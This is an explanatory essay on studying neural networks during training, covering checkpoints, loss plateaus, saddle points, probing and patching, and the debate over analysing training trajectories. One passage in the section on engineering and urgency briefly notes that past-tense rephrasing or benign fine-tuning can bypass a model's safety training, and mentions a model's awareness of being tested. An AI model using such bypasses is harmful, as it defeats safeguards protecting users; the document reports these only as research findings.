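# Studying neural networks during training: checkpoints, plateaus, saddle points and loss curves

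## How a network is trained, and what is recorded along the way

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program starts with random values and changes them by small amounts, more than a million times for some large models, until the function's outputs are close to the ones its developers want. Most research on neural networks examines only the final values, but a smaller line of research also examines the intermediate ones to find out when and how a network develops its final behavior.

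### Loss, gradient and learning rate

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of a training system: an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. The architecture is the form of the function f(x; θ), where x is an input and θ stands for all the parameters. The loss L(θ) expresses the task as a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data. A language model predicts how a text continues, and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece of text that came next, averaged over many pieces. For a single piece, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

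The simplest learning rule is gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here t counts steps. The gradient ∇L has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. Because of the minus sign, each parameter moves in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η scales the size of the move. For example, if L = θ² for a single parameter θ, the gradient at θ = 3 is 6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 2.4 and cuts the loss from 9 to 5.76. People often picture the loss as the height of a surface above the space of parameters, and training as a walk downhill. This picture is useful as long as one remembers that the space may have billions of dimensions.

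Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take far too much computation. The program draws a small batch of examples, computes the gradient on those, takes a step, and repeats with a new batch. The steps are noisy because the batches differ, but the textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* points out that this noise can knock the parameters out of a shallow dip in the loss. Most language models also use a refined rule such as Adam, which keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to adjust that parameter's step.

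Training starts from random parameter values and uses the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs of the same code with different seeds follow different paths and end at different parameters.

### One run from start to finish

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full account of training language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Training began with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge and varied body of text. The smaller model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which took roughly 1.4 million steps.

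The learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps, called the warm-up, to a peak of 0.0003, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. Partway through, the team stretched the second half of this curve to fit in more data. Two shorter stages followed, first midtraining on 100 billion tokens with extra mathematics, code and question answering, then training on 50 billion tokens that included long documents.

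Post-training is everything that follows, and it turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions or carries out instructions. The Olmo team first trained the model to imitate example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well, such as answers that a program verifies as correct.

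### Checkpoints, trajectories and logs

The trajectory is the path the parameters take from the start of training to its end. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment on that path. The loss curve plots the network's average error against training time, and a plateau is a stretch in which the loss hardly falls. A transition is a comparatively fast change in the network's behaviour or internal structure.

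Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can restart training after a machine crashes. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on storage systems for large runs, notes that restarting requires the optimizer's running averages as well as the parameters, and that these averages account for most of the file. Even without the optimizer's data, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving a copy at each of 1.4 million steps would take about 20 petabytes. Developers therefore keep only some checkpoints. *XLM* (2025), which describes a software library for training language models, includes a routine that keeps them only at milestone intervals.

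Logs take up far less space than checkpoints. They typically contain the loss at each step, the learning rate, the overall size of the gradient, and occasionally the loss on validation text, which the developers keep out of training. The monitoring record for *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil-first language model, included the step, throughput, loss, validation trend and processor use. For much of that run, the copying program backed up the checkpoints but left the step-by-step measurements on the rented machine, where a failure would have destroyed them.

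Simon and colleagues stress that a researcher could in principle record every parameter, gradient, loss value and activation (a value the network computes internally from an input). In practice, the training program overwrites nearly all of this data. It discards the gradient for a batch after each step and keeps only the average of the losses on single examples. Recovering the parameters between two checkpoints requires repeating the run exactly.

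Public records of training vary in how complete they are. Pythia is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released for the study of training. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) counts 154 public checkpoints for each model size: step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on by doubling up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Late in the run, consecutive checkpoints are about 2.1 billion training tokens apart. The two smallest Pythia models have no public record of training loss. The developers of Olmo 3 released all the intermediate checkpoints they had kept, along with training logs, but researchers who use such collections select only some of the checkpoints. For example, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) samples 21 points from a first stage that ended at step 1,413,814.

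Some experiments restart training from an old checkpoint, which continues the original run only if the rest of the training setup is restored too. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) resumed an earlier 7-billion-parameter Olmo model at step 925,000 and restored the optimizer's state, the original data stream and the learning-rate schedule. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a report on speech recognition, warns that two consecutive jobs of 20,000 steps generally do not equal one job of 40,000, because a restart can rebuild the optimizer, the schedule, the random sampler or the position in the data differently.

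The learning-rate schedule also affects how to interpret a checkpoint. A model saved a quarter of the way through a long run was still training at a high learning rate, whereas a short run planned to end there would have lowered the rate by then. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models trained for exactly those amounts, and the checkpoints score worse. Checkpoints are therefore good evidence about the run they come from, but they are poor substitutes for finished models trained on less data.

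### Where the gradient is zero

If the gradient is zero, the update leaves the parameters unchanged, so plain gradient descent stops. Such a setting of the parameters is called a critical point. It may be a local minimum, where no small move lowers the loss, a local maximum, where no small move raises it, or a saddle point, where some small moves lower the loss and others raise it.

The standard example of a saddle point is the origin of f(x, y) = x² − y². The gradient is (2x, −2y), which is zero only there. Moving along x from the origin raises f and moving along y lowers it, so the surface is shaped like a riding saddle.

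Telling the cases apart requires curvature. The Hessian is the square table of second derivatives, with an entry for every pair of parameters. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. For x² − y², they are 2 and −2. A critical point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, a local maximum if all are negative, and a saddle if some are positive and some are negative.

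If the Hessian at a critical point has a zero eigenvalue, the point is degenerate, and the Hessian may not determine whether it is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. For example, the function x³ has zero slope and curvature at x = 0, yet a step to the left lowers it. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (2021) therefore separates strict saddles, whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, from non-strict saddles, whose Hessian has zero eigenvalues and no negative ones. Zero eigenvalues can also occur where a connected set of points has the same loss. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) compares one such case to the bottom of a wine bottle, where every point on a circle is a minimum of equal depth.

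In networks with many spare parameters, most critical points are degenerate, according to *Convergence of high-index saddle dynamics for degenerate saddle points on critical manifolds* (2026). Its example is a saddle in a network with six neurons (the simple units that make up a layer), which has five negative eigenvalues, five zero eigenvalues and eight positive ones. The index of a saddle is its number of negative eigenvalues, here five. Some researchers instead use "index" for the fraction of eigenvalues that are negative, including Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*.

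Symmetry can lead a network to a saddle point. In *CSC321 Lecture 7*, Grosse considers two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights. They receive identical updates, so they stay identical throughout training. Training can then stop at the best weights possible for two identical neurons, even though making them different would lower the loss further. If their weights differ slightly at the start, the neurons can drift apart, which is one reason to initialize weights with small random values.

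### Why a plateau does not prove a saddle

Training almost never lands exactly on a saddle, but passing close to one is enough to slow it. For example, gradient descent on f = x² − y² with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2 at each step. Starting from x = 1, y = 0.001, f drops from 1 to about 0.01 in ten steps as x shrinks. It then stays within 0.01 of zero from step 11 to step 25, while y is still tiny, and falls to about −1 by step 38. If y starts at 0.000001 instead, the flat stretch lasts until step 63. The values of f during the stall are no guide to how much longer it will last. Theorists use the term saddle-to-saddle dynamics for training that slows down near one saddle after another, with a quick fall in loss between them.

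A loss curve can also plateau with no critical point anywhere, because a small gradient is enough to make each step achieve little. *Optimization and Deep Learning* gives the example of tanh(x), which flattens out towards 1 as x grows. At x = 4 its slope is 0.0013, so descent is slow for a long time, yet the slope is not exactly zero at any x. A learning rate near the lowest value in its schedule can also flatten a loss curve.

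Numerical searches for critical points can also mislead. Frye and colleagues define gradient-flat points, where the Hessian has zero curvature along the direction of the gradient. The loss is locally a straight slope in that direction, and common search methods can converge to such a point even though it is not a critical point. In their two-parameter example, the slope where the search gets stuck is about 3.3, not zero. Showing that a plateau comes from a saddle therefore requires measuring the gradient and obtaining some information about the Hessian, which has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a network with 7 billion parameters.

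### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model turns each token of the input into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ, with some rescaling left out, as

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)), then h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running total h is the residual stream. Every component reads from it and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all earlier components.

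The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position in the text, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then moves a weighted mixture of their information to that position. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

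After its last layer, the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities, so adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to any other token's by about 2.7.

### Probing, ablation and patching

A checkpoint is a complete working network, which means that methods built for finished models apply to every saved state.

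Probing means training a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from the network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. High accuracy means that the activations contain this information in a form the probe can extract, but later layers may not use it. A powerful probe may also succeed by memorising its examples. As a check, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and measuring how much more accurate it is on the real ones.

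Ablation removes a component and measures how the output changes. The crudest version replaces the component's activations with zeros. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and the component may never produce it, so the output can get worse just because later layers receive unfamiliar input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors two substitutes: the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input. Both delete what varies between inputs and keep what is constant, such as general grammatical processing. With either substitute, a weak effect is hard to interpret because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

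Activation patching replaces a network's internal value on one input with the value from a chosen second input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's output with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The two prompts share their language, grammar and topic, so patching a component that handles only those changes nothing.

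Putting activations from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the original activations were necessary for the behaviour, while putting normal activations into an altered run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a component fires only when two earlier components both supply the right signal. The first test finds both earlier components, because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. The second test misses them when it is applied to one component at a time, because restoring only one doesn't bring the behaviour back.

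## The argument over whether the finished model is enough

Most researchers apply probing, ablation and patching only to the finished network, a natural choice because that is the version people will use. Critics think the finished network's structure is partly left over from how it formed, and that researchers misread it when they ignore that history.

### Just-so stories about trained networks

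Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, named the habit in *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient (2023). A researcher finds a tidy pattern in a trained network, thinks of a purpose for it, and assumes that the network relies on it. Saphra compares this to folklore about how the leopard got its spots. Evolutionary biology suggests other explanations. The pattern may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but is no longer used. Or it may be a side effect that never did anything. Leftovers are plausible in language models because the models change so much during training, starting out with little more than the statistics of short word sequences.

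In one of her examples, words that are close together in a sentence's syntax tree have similar internal vectors in some language models. The similarity could be evidence that the models parse sentences, but it could also arise just because words in the same phrase, such as "football match", often occur together. Saphra is more confident that some models build hierarchy because of the way they learn. They encode local information first, and they learn long-distance relations more easily when they can assemble them from short, familiar phrases.

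A better example comes from her own research. She and her coauthors had fine-tuned text classifiers with many seeds and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that each cluster was a separate basin, a low region of the loss surface that traps a run once it enters. But the worse cluster might just have held slower runs that would have joined the better one with more training. Checkpoints helped settle the question by showing that models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, although some other models did cross to the better one.

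She proposes repeating any analysis of a trained model on several earlier checkpoints. She concedes that a causal claim requires an intervention as well as observations of a training run, just as research on antibiotic resistance requires exposing bacteria to antibiotics. She also concedes that some claims can be tested without the training history, such as the claim that a neuron activates when a certain property is present. She says the checkpoint analysis takes very little extra work, which is true only if somebody has saved the checkpoints. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she notes that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, even when they give some access to a model's internals, and that access to more than one run of a large model is rarer still.

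### What different researchers want from the trajectory

Saphra's essay uses the trajectory mainly to check explanations of the final model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper that Saphra co-wrote, want to control what training produces. They regard a model as a snapshot of an ongoing process, and they criticise developers for patching its flaws after training. For instance, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without fixing the underlying bias.

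Biderman and colleagues propose to measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before: predicting a property of a model before its run ends, intervening when a run is heading toward a bad result, and designing a training procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance. The third is still a long way off. For example, developers might want an image model to depict women in each profession at the rates in US labour statistics. Matching the training images to those rates isn't enough, and according to the paper no current training method achieves the goal. The three abilities are only signs of understanding, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything.

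In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) hope to understand a network by following its formation one phase transition at a time, as a developmental biologist follows an embryo. They use "phase transition" in the sense used in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. The theory studies a probability distribution over parameter settings that gives more weight to settings that fit the data. As more data arrives, this distribution can jump from one kind of setting to another that better balances accuracy and complexity, and this jump is the phase transition. A training run follows one parameter setting as it changes, not a distribution, so it is only a conjecture that most sudden changes seen during training are phase transitions in this sense.

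Hoogland and colleagues list several ways the plan could fail. Most structure might form gradually. Transitions might be so frequent that identifying them simplifies nothing, or each one might involve most of the network. The structures they create might also never add up to an account of the whole network. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the agenda, liked it but doubted that transitions should be central to it, because the theory might explain generalisation with or without them. John Wentworth, another commenter, thought Hoogland and colleagues had undersold transitions. He argued that a model changes slowly enough between transitions for an observer to see where it is heading, so the transitions are the moments that matter for safety.

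Simon and colleagues propose a theory they call learning mechanics, which would describe training the way physics describes moving bodies. They want equations derived from first principles and checked by simple experiments, with clear statements of where they break down. The equations would describe coarse statistics of a training run, not what a particular circuit means. Simon and colleagues leave that to interpretability, which they compare to biology. They do expect to help interpretability researchers, for example by working out when a circuit should occupy only a few of a network's components, which those researchers often just assume.

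Suppose a model's loss drops abruptly at step 5,000. Saphra would check whether a structure she had found in the final model appeared at that point. Biderman and colleagues would ask whether anyone could have foreseen the drop and changed its outcome. Hoogland and colleagues would treat it as a candidate phase transition and look for the weights involved. Simon and colleagues would look for an equation that predicts a drop at step 5,000.

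### Causal tests on the deployed model

The simplest objection to studying training is that only the deployed model matters. Its behaviour depends on its parameters and its input, so two training runs that reached identical parameters by different routes would produce models that behave identically. In principle, the final checkpoint therefore contains everything anyone needs to know about what the model will do. Causal tests can extract some of this information. If ablating a component ruins a model's French, that component seems to matter for French, however it developed during training.

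Saphra replies in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, a later post on her own site. Some models that learn by filling in missing words have attention heads that track grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject. Removing these heads damages the model more than removing others. But the heads may have been useful only early in training. If the model later learned a better method, and other components had come to cancel the heads' noise, removing the heads would upset that balance and hurt performance even though the model no longer needs them. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a model needed a trait only to reach its final solution, tests on the finished model will make the trait look unimportant.

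This reply works better for the second mistake than for the first. A more careful test on the finished model, such as removing the heads together with the components suspected of cancelling them, might expose a vestigial structure. But no test on the final parameters can reveal a dependence that existed only earlier in training. Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way, and the objection is strong for the first question but weak for the second. Someone deciding only whether to release a particular model may not need to know why it works as it does. The reason matters much more to someone about to train the next model, particularly since a feature of the final model can turn out to be unnecessary or even harmful, as neurons that respond to a single class of image did.

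### If every path leads to the same place

A more serious objection is that the path may not affect where training ends. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different seeds, widths and even architectures learn similar internal representations, and more so as they get larger and better. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues add that the similarity depends heavily on how one measures it.

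Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, turned this idea into something measurable. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on random batches. Let S be the training set, and let a function f be the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed set of test inputs. A network with randomly drawn parameters computes f with some probability P(f). If one keeps only the draws that fit S perfectly, each function that fits S has probability

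P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. This is a Bayesian posterior, and it contains no learning rate, no steps and no path. The team compared it with P_SGD(f | S), the probability that a training run ends at f, which they estimated by training between 10,000 and a million networks for each setup and counting. For P_B they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

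The two probabilities agreed closely across several architectures, datasets and optimizers. P_B varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions, and training nearly always produced one of the few with the highest values, which were simple and made few errors. Mingard and colleagues concluded that gradient descent mostly finds what random sampling would have found, with smaller corrections that depend on settings such as batch size. On this view, studying the path a network takes during training would explain only those corrections.

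The result covers only tasks with two classes, and two networks that gave the same test labels counted as the same function even if they computed them with different circuits. Later research has found a larger role for gradient descent. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They used a random-walk method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. With 30 handwritten digits to learn from, the typical setting that fitted all of them got 28.5% of new digits right, while gradient training on the same network reached 58.7%. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The advantage of gradient descent therefore shrank from about 30 points to 13.5, and nobody knows whether it would vanish with realistic amounts of data.

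In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that the answer depends on the network's architecture. They analysed matrix factorization, a simplified network that reconstructs a matrix from partial measurements. For certain activation functions, as the network gets wider, drawing random weights until some fit the data becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. Gradient descent is known to generalise well in such cases. But in the linear version, making the network deeper improves random drawing until it generalises perfectly.

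None of this quite settles whether the path matters, because gradient descent could differ from random sampling and still take every run to the same place. One has to compare runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did so with five seeds for each of five small Pythia models, the largest of which has 410 million parameters. They measured how far apart two runs' next-token probabilities were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

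KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

The sum is over all possible next tokens s, and it is zero when the two runs make identical predictions. The runs became more alike between about steps 16 and 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, and then slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest hardly did. On rare words, the runs ended further apart than they had started. The loss fell throughout, so neither a loss curve nor a final checkpoint would have shown these changes. The learning rate was still warming up in the early steps, which may have affected the timing.

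So the objection is partly right, and probably more right for large models and common words. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why this matters in practice. If small changes in training strongly affect the final model (path dependence), a check halfway through is likely to remain valid and an early intervention can have a lasting effect. If they don't, late reorganisation may undo whatever the check found. One commenter expected almost no path dependence in most current architectures, while another pointed to reinforcement learning, where different seeds often give quite different results. A third took the sudden formation of induction heads, at about the same point in models of many sizes, as evidence against path dependence. This observation is also a reason to study trajectories, because it suggests that they can be regular even when they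 don't affect the final model.

### Engineering and urgency

Other critics accept that the trajectory may hold answers but doubt that anyone needs them. In a 2017 conference talk, Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objected that engineering has almost always come before theory, as when people built telescopes before they had optics and steam engines before they had thermodynamics. Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that he was asking only for simple experiments and theorems that would let researchers share what they had learned, not for mathematics for its own sake.

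Simon and colleagues use the steam engine to argue the opposite, since thermodynamics went on to explain far more than engines. They can also point to practical results such as the discovery of how the learning rate should scale with a network's width, which lets developers tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. However, the theory strictly applies to very wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. The method saves computation but has no bearing on whether the model is honest, so it offers limited support for the larger hopes of Biderman and colleagues.

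The argument from urgency is harder to answer. It holds that if dangerous systems could arrive within a few years, working on a theory that takes decades is a poor use of effort. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress with today's models. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited research at Anthropic on a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested, in which simply steering the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

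Biderman and colleagues accept that developers need quick fixes, but argue that fixes applied after training keep failing because they leave the source of the behaviour in place. For instance, further training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, and rephrasing a forbidden question in the past tense can bypass it. These failures show that the fixes are brittle, but not that studying trajectories will produce sturdier ones in time. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen the uses of their theories either. That is true, but the same argument would justify almost any basic research.

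### The end state usually comes first

Even methods for studying training can depend on analysing the finished model first. A progress measure is a quantity computed from a network's internals that tracks a mechanism as it forms, before behaviour changes. To build one, researchers usually identify the finished circuit in the trained network, then go back through the checkpoints to see when it appeared. They did this for grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and generalises only much later. Daniel Murfet, one of the founders of developmental interpretability, guessed in a comment on the 2023 agenda that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition, so researchers would not need to replay its formation step by step.

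Researchers who want to explain a known behaviour can discover the circuit first. They can then apply a measure based on it to other checkpoints and seeds, and learn things about timing that they could not have learned from the final model. But such a measure will miss any structure that appeared and then dissolved before the end of training, and it cannot help forecast a behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Measures that require no known circuit might help with forecasting. Murfet reported that, in his group's limited experience, complexity measures related to the local learning coefficient had signalled a transition before performance on the training and test data did.

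### Four claims to test

Much of this disagreement is about facts. The case for studying trajectories rests on four claims, any of which could be true without the others.

1. **The trajectory reveals causes that the final state hides.** The best evidence would be an experiment in which changing one thing partway through training alters the final model, in a way that tests on the final model alone would have missed or got wrong.
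2. **Intermediate states have structure of their own.** A network halfway through training should contain organised mechanisms or follow identifiable strategies, some of which later disappear. If it is only a blurrier version of the final network, this claim is false.
3. **Timing ties structure to function.** If a circuit produces an ability, the two should appear together, in run after run. A shared cause such as a change in the learning rate could produce the same coincidence, so researchers also have to advance or delay the circuit and see whether the ability moves with it.
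4. **The trajectory allows forecasts and timely intervention.** A forecast has to come early enough to act on and has to beat cheap alternatives, such as training a smaller model to completion or testing the large one when it is done. The intervention must then have an effect that lasts to the end of training.

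## Theory: why learning pauses near saddle points

For some very simple networks, one can calculate by hand when the loss will stall, what the network will have learned by then and what it will learn next. These cases give the clearest support for the claim that intermediate states have structure of their own, though it is less clear how much of this applies to larger networks.

### A product of two weights

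The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. Without any nonlinearity, it multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so all it computes is the product s = ab. If the correct multiplier is σ, the loss is

L = ½(σ − ab)²

Theorists usually replace gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit as the learning rate goes to zero. Time then runs continuously, and one step at learning rate η counts as a time of η, so t = 1 corresponds to 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The two weights obey

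da/dt = b(σ − ab), db/dt = a(σ − ab)

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight. When a and b are both tiny, they barely move even if the error is large, so the loss stalls. The Hessian at the critical point a = b = 0 has eigenvalues σ and −σ, so this point is a strict saddle. The loss falls in the direction where a and b grow together.

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the product obeys

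ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

This is the equation for a population that grows exponentially while it is small and levels off at a ceiling, here σ. Starting from s₀, the product reaches σ/2 at

t = ln(σ/s₀ − 1) / (2σ)

The plateau lengthens only logarithmically as s₀ shrinks. The rise from 10% to 90% of σ takes about 2.2/σ whatever the value of s₀, so the loss drops just as steeply after a longer plateau.

The plateau comes from multiplying layers together, and a network with no hidden layer doesn't have one. Its single weight w obeys dw/dt = σ − w, so w moves fastest at the start and covers half the distance to σ by t = 0.69 for every σ.

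### Two modes and two drops

Two such products, s₁ and s₂, with targets of 3 and 1, have a combined loss of ½(3 − s₁)² + ½(1 − s₂)². Both products start at 10⁻⁶.

| Time | s₁ (target 3) | s₂ (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.000 |
| 1.5 | 0.008 | 0.00002 | 4.976 |
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 0.00015 | 1.530 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.0004 | 0.508 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.003 | 0.497 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.022 | 0.479 |
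| 6.9 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

The loss stays near 5, drops to about 0.5 around t = 2.5, and stays there until it drops to zero around t = 6.9. On the plateau near 0.5, the network has learned the strong component and almost nothing of the weak one, which puts it near a second saddle at s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 0. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 6, 1, 0 and −1. The negative eigenvalue corresponds to the component that the network has yet to learn. The zero eigenvalue arises because one weight in the first pair can grow while the other shrinks, leaving their product unchanged.

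The network keeps learning during the plateau. Between t = 3 and t = 5, s₂ grows more than fiftyfold, but the loss falls by only 0.03 because s₂ is still far from 1.

### Deep linear networks

The two-mode example is less artificial than it looks. A deep linear network is a neural network without its nonlinearities, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Extra layers don't expand what the network can compute, because a product of matrices is another matrix, but they change how it learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the learning dynamics for one hidden layer in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

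They assumed whitened inputs, which have equal variances and no correlations with one another. The matrix of correlations between inputs and desired outputs then contains everything the network can learn from the data. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs, and its singular value σ measures how strongly the two are correlated.

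Within a mode, the weights in the two layers strengthen each other, just as a and b do above. Weights in different modes compete. If the starting weights keep the modes apart, there is no competition and each mode follows ds/dt = 2s(σ − s) exactly. Learning a mode then takes time roughly proportional to 1/σ, so the network learns the strongest correlations first.

An ordinary random start does not keep the modes apart, so Saxe and colleagues checked the formula by simulation. They generated 32 items with 1,000 features each from a branching tree, so that items on nearby branches had similar features. The formula approximated the simulated learning curves reasonably well, although competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. A network with tanh neurons learned the modes in similar steps, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this similarity probably depends on the task.

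They also drew on an older result about where training can end. For example, if the hidden layer can represent only ten modes, the only stable end point is the one where the network has learned the ten strongest. Every other resting point is a saddle, so a deep linear network of this kind can learn slowly but cannot get permanently stuck at a bad local minimum.

### Narrow networks inside wide ones

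On its middle plateau, the two-mode network computes the best answer a one-mode network could give. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) had already found a general reason for this that applies to nonlinear networks.

Adding a neuron to a network with one hidden layer can turn a single critical point into a line of critical points. Suppose the network is at a critical point, the new neuron copies the incoming weights of an existing one, and the existing neuron's outgoing weight v is split between the two as λv and (1 − λ)v. The larger network then gives the same output as the smaller one for every input, and its gradient is also zero. The gradient for an outgoing weight depends only on the errors and the neuron's activity, which haven't changed. The gradient for the incoming weights is the old one, which was zero, multiplied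 by λ or 1 − λ. This holds for any λ, and varying λ traces out the line.

A second construction adds a neuron whose input and outgoing weights are all zero. Neither construction depends on the data or the loss function. So if the best solution for a five-neuron network still makes errors, every wider version of the network contains that solution as a point where gradient descent can stall.

To determine whether such a place is a saddle, Fukumizu and Amari start from a local minimum of the smaller network. They prove that adding a zero-weight neuron always gives a saddle. With a copied neuron, the line consists either entirely of saddles or partly of local minima and partly of saddles, depending on the errors and on the curvature of the activation function. In the mixed case, noisy training could stall while the noise moves the parameters back and forth along the minima, where the loss is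 constant, until they happen to reach the saddles and escape.

In *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) later compared three ways of placing a narrow network inside a wider one. They found that the flat regions around the embedded solution have different shapes in networks with smooth neurons than in networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

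The last intermediate state can be better than the final one. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, studied a network with two tanh neurons that learns from noisy samples of 2 tanh(x), a function that one neuron could compute. Training passes through a plateau, comes close to the true function, then moves away and settles on a solution that fits the noise. With noisy samples, the true function is almost never a critical point of the training loss, so training cannot stop there. Maleknia and Sato propose that saddles also shape the slow passage near the true function, but this is a conjecture supported by simulations of a very small model.

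### From one saddle to the next

Embedded solutions explain where training could stall, but not why it would go there. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) addresses this for a broad family of networks. It describes a layer as a sum of contributions from units, which are neurons in an ordinary layer, kernels in a convolutional layer (small pattern detectors that slide across an image) or heads in an attention layer.

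They first extend the list of embedded critical points. Adding a copy of an existing unit produces one in any of these architectures, and adding a unit with zero weights does so wherever such a unit outputs zero. If a unit's output scales in proportion to its incoming weights, as with ReLU neurons, the added unit can also be a rescaled copy of an existing one. If the output is linear in those weights, it can be a mixture of several existing units. These additions matter because the saddles that training visits in their examples involve zero-weight units, rescaled copies and mixtures, but not plain copies.

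An invariant manifold is a set of parameter settings that gradient flow never leaves if it starts there. Grosse's two identical neurons are confined to such a manifold and can never become different. Zhang and colleagues prove that the other relationships also persist, so zero-weight units keep zero weights, and rescaled copies and mixtures stay that way. A network with 100 neurons may therefore be confined to functions that three neurons could compute, which gives it an effective width of three.

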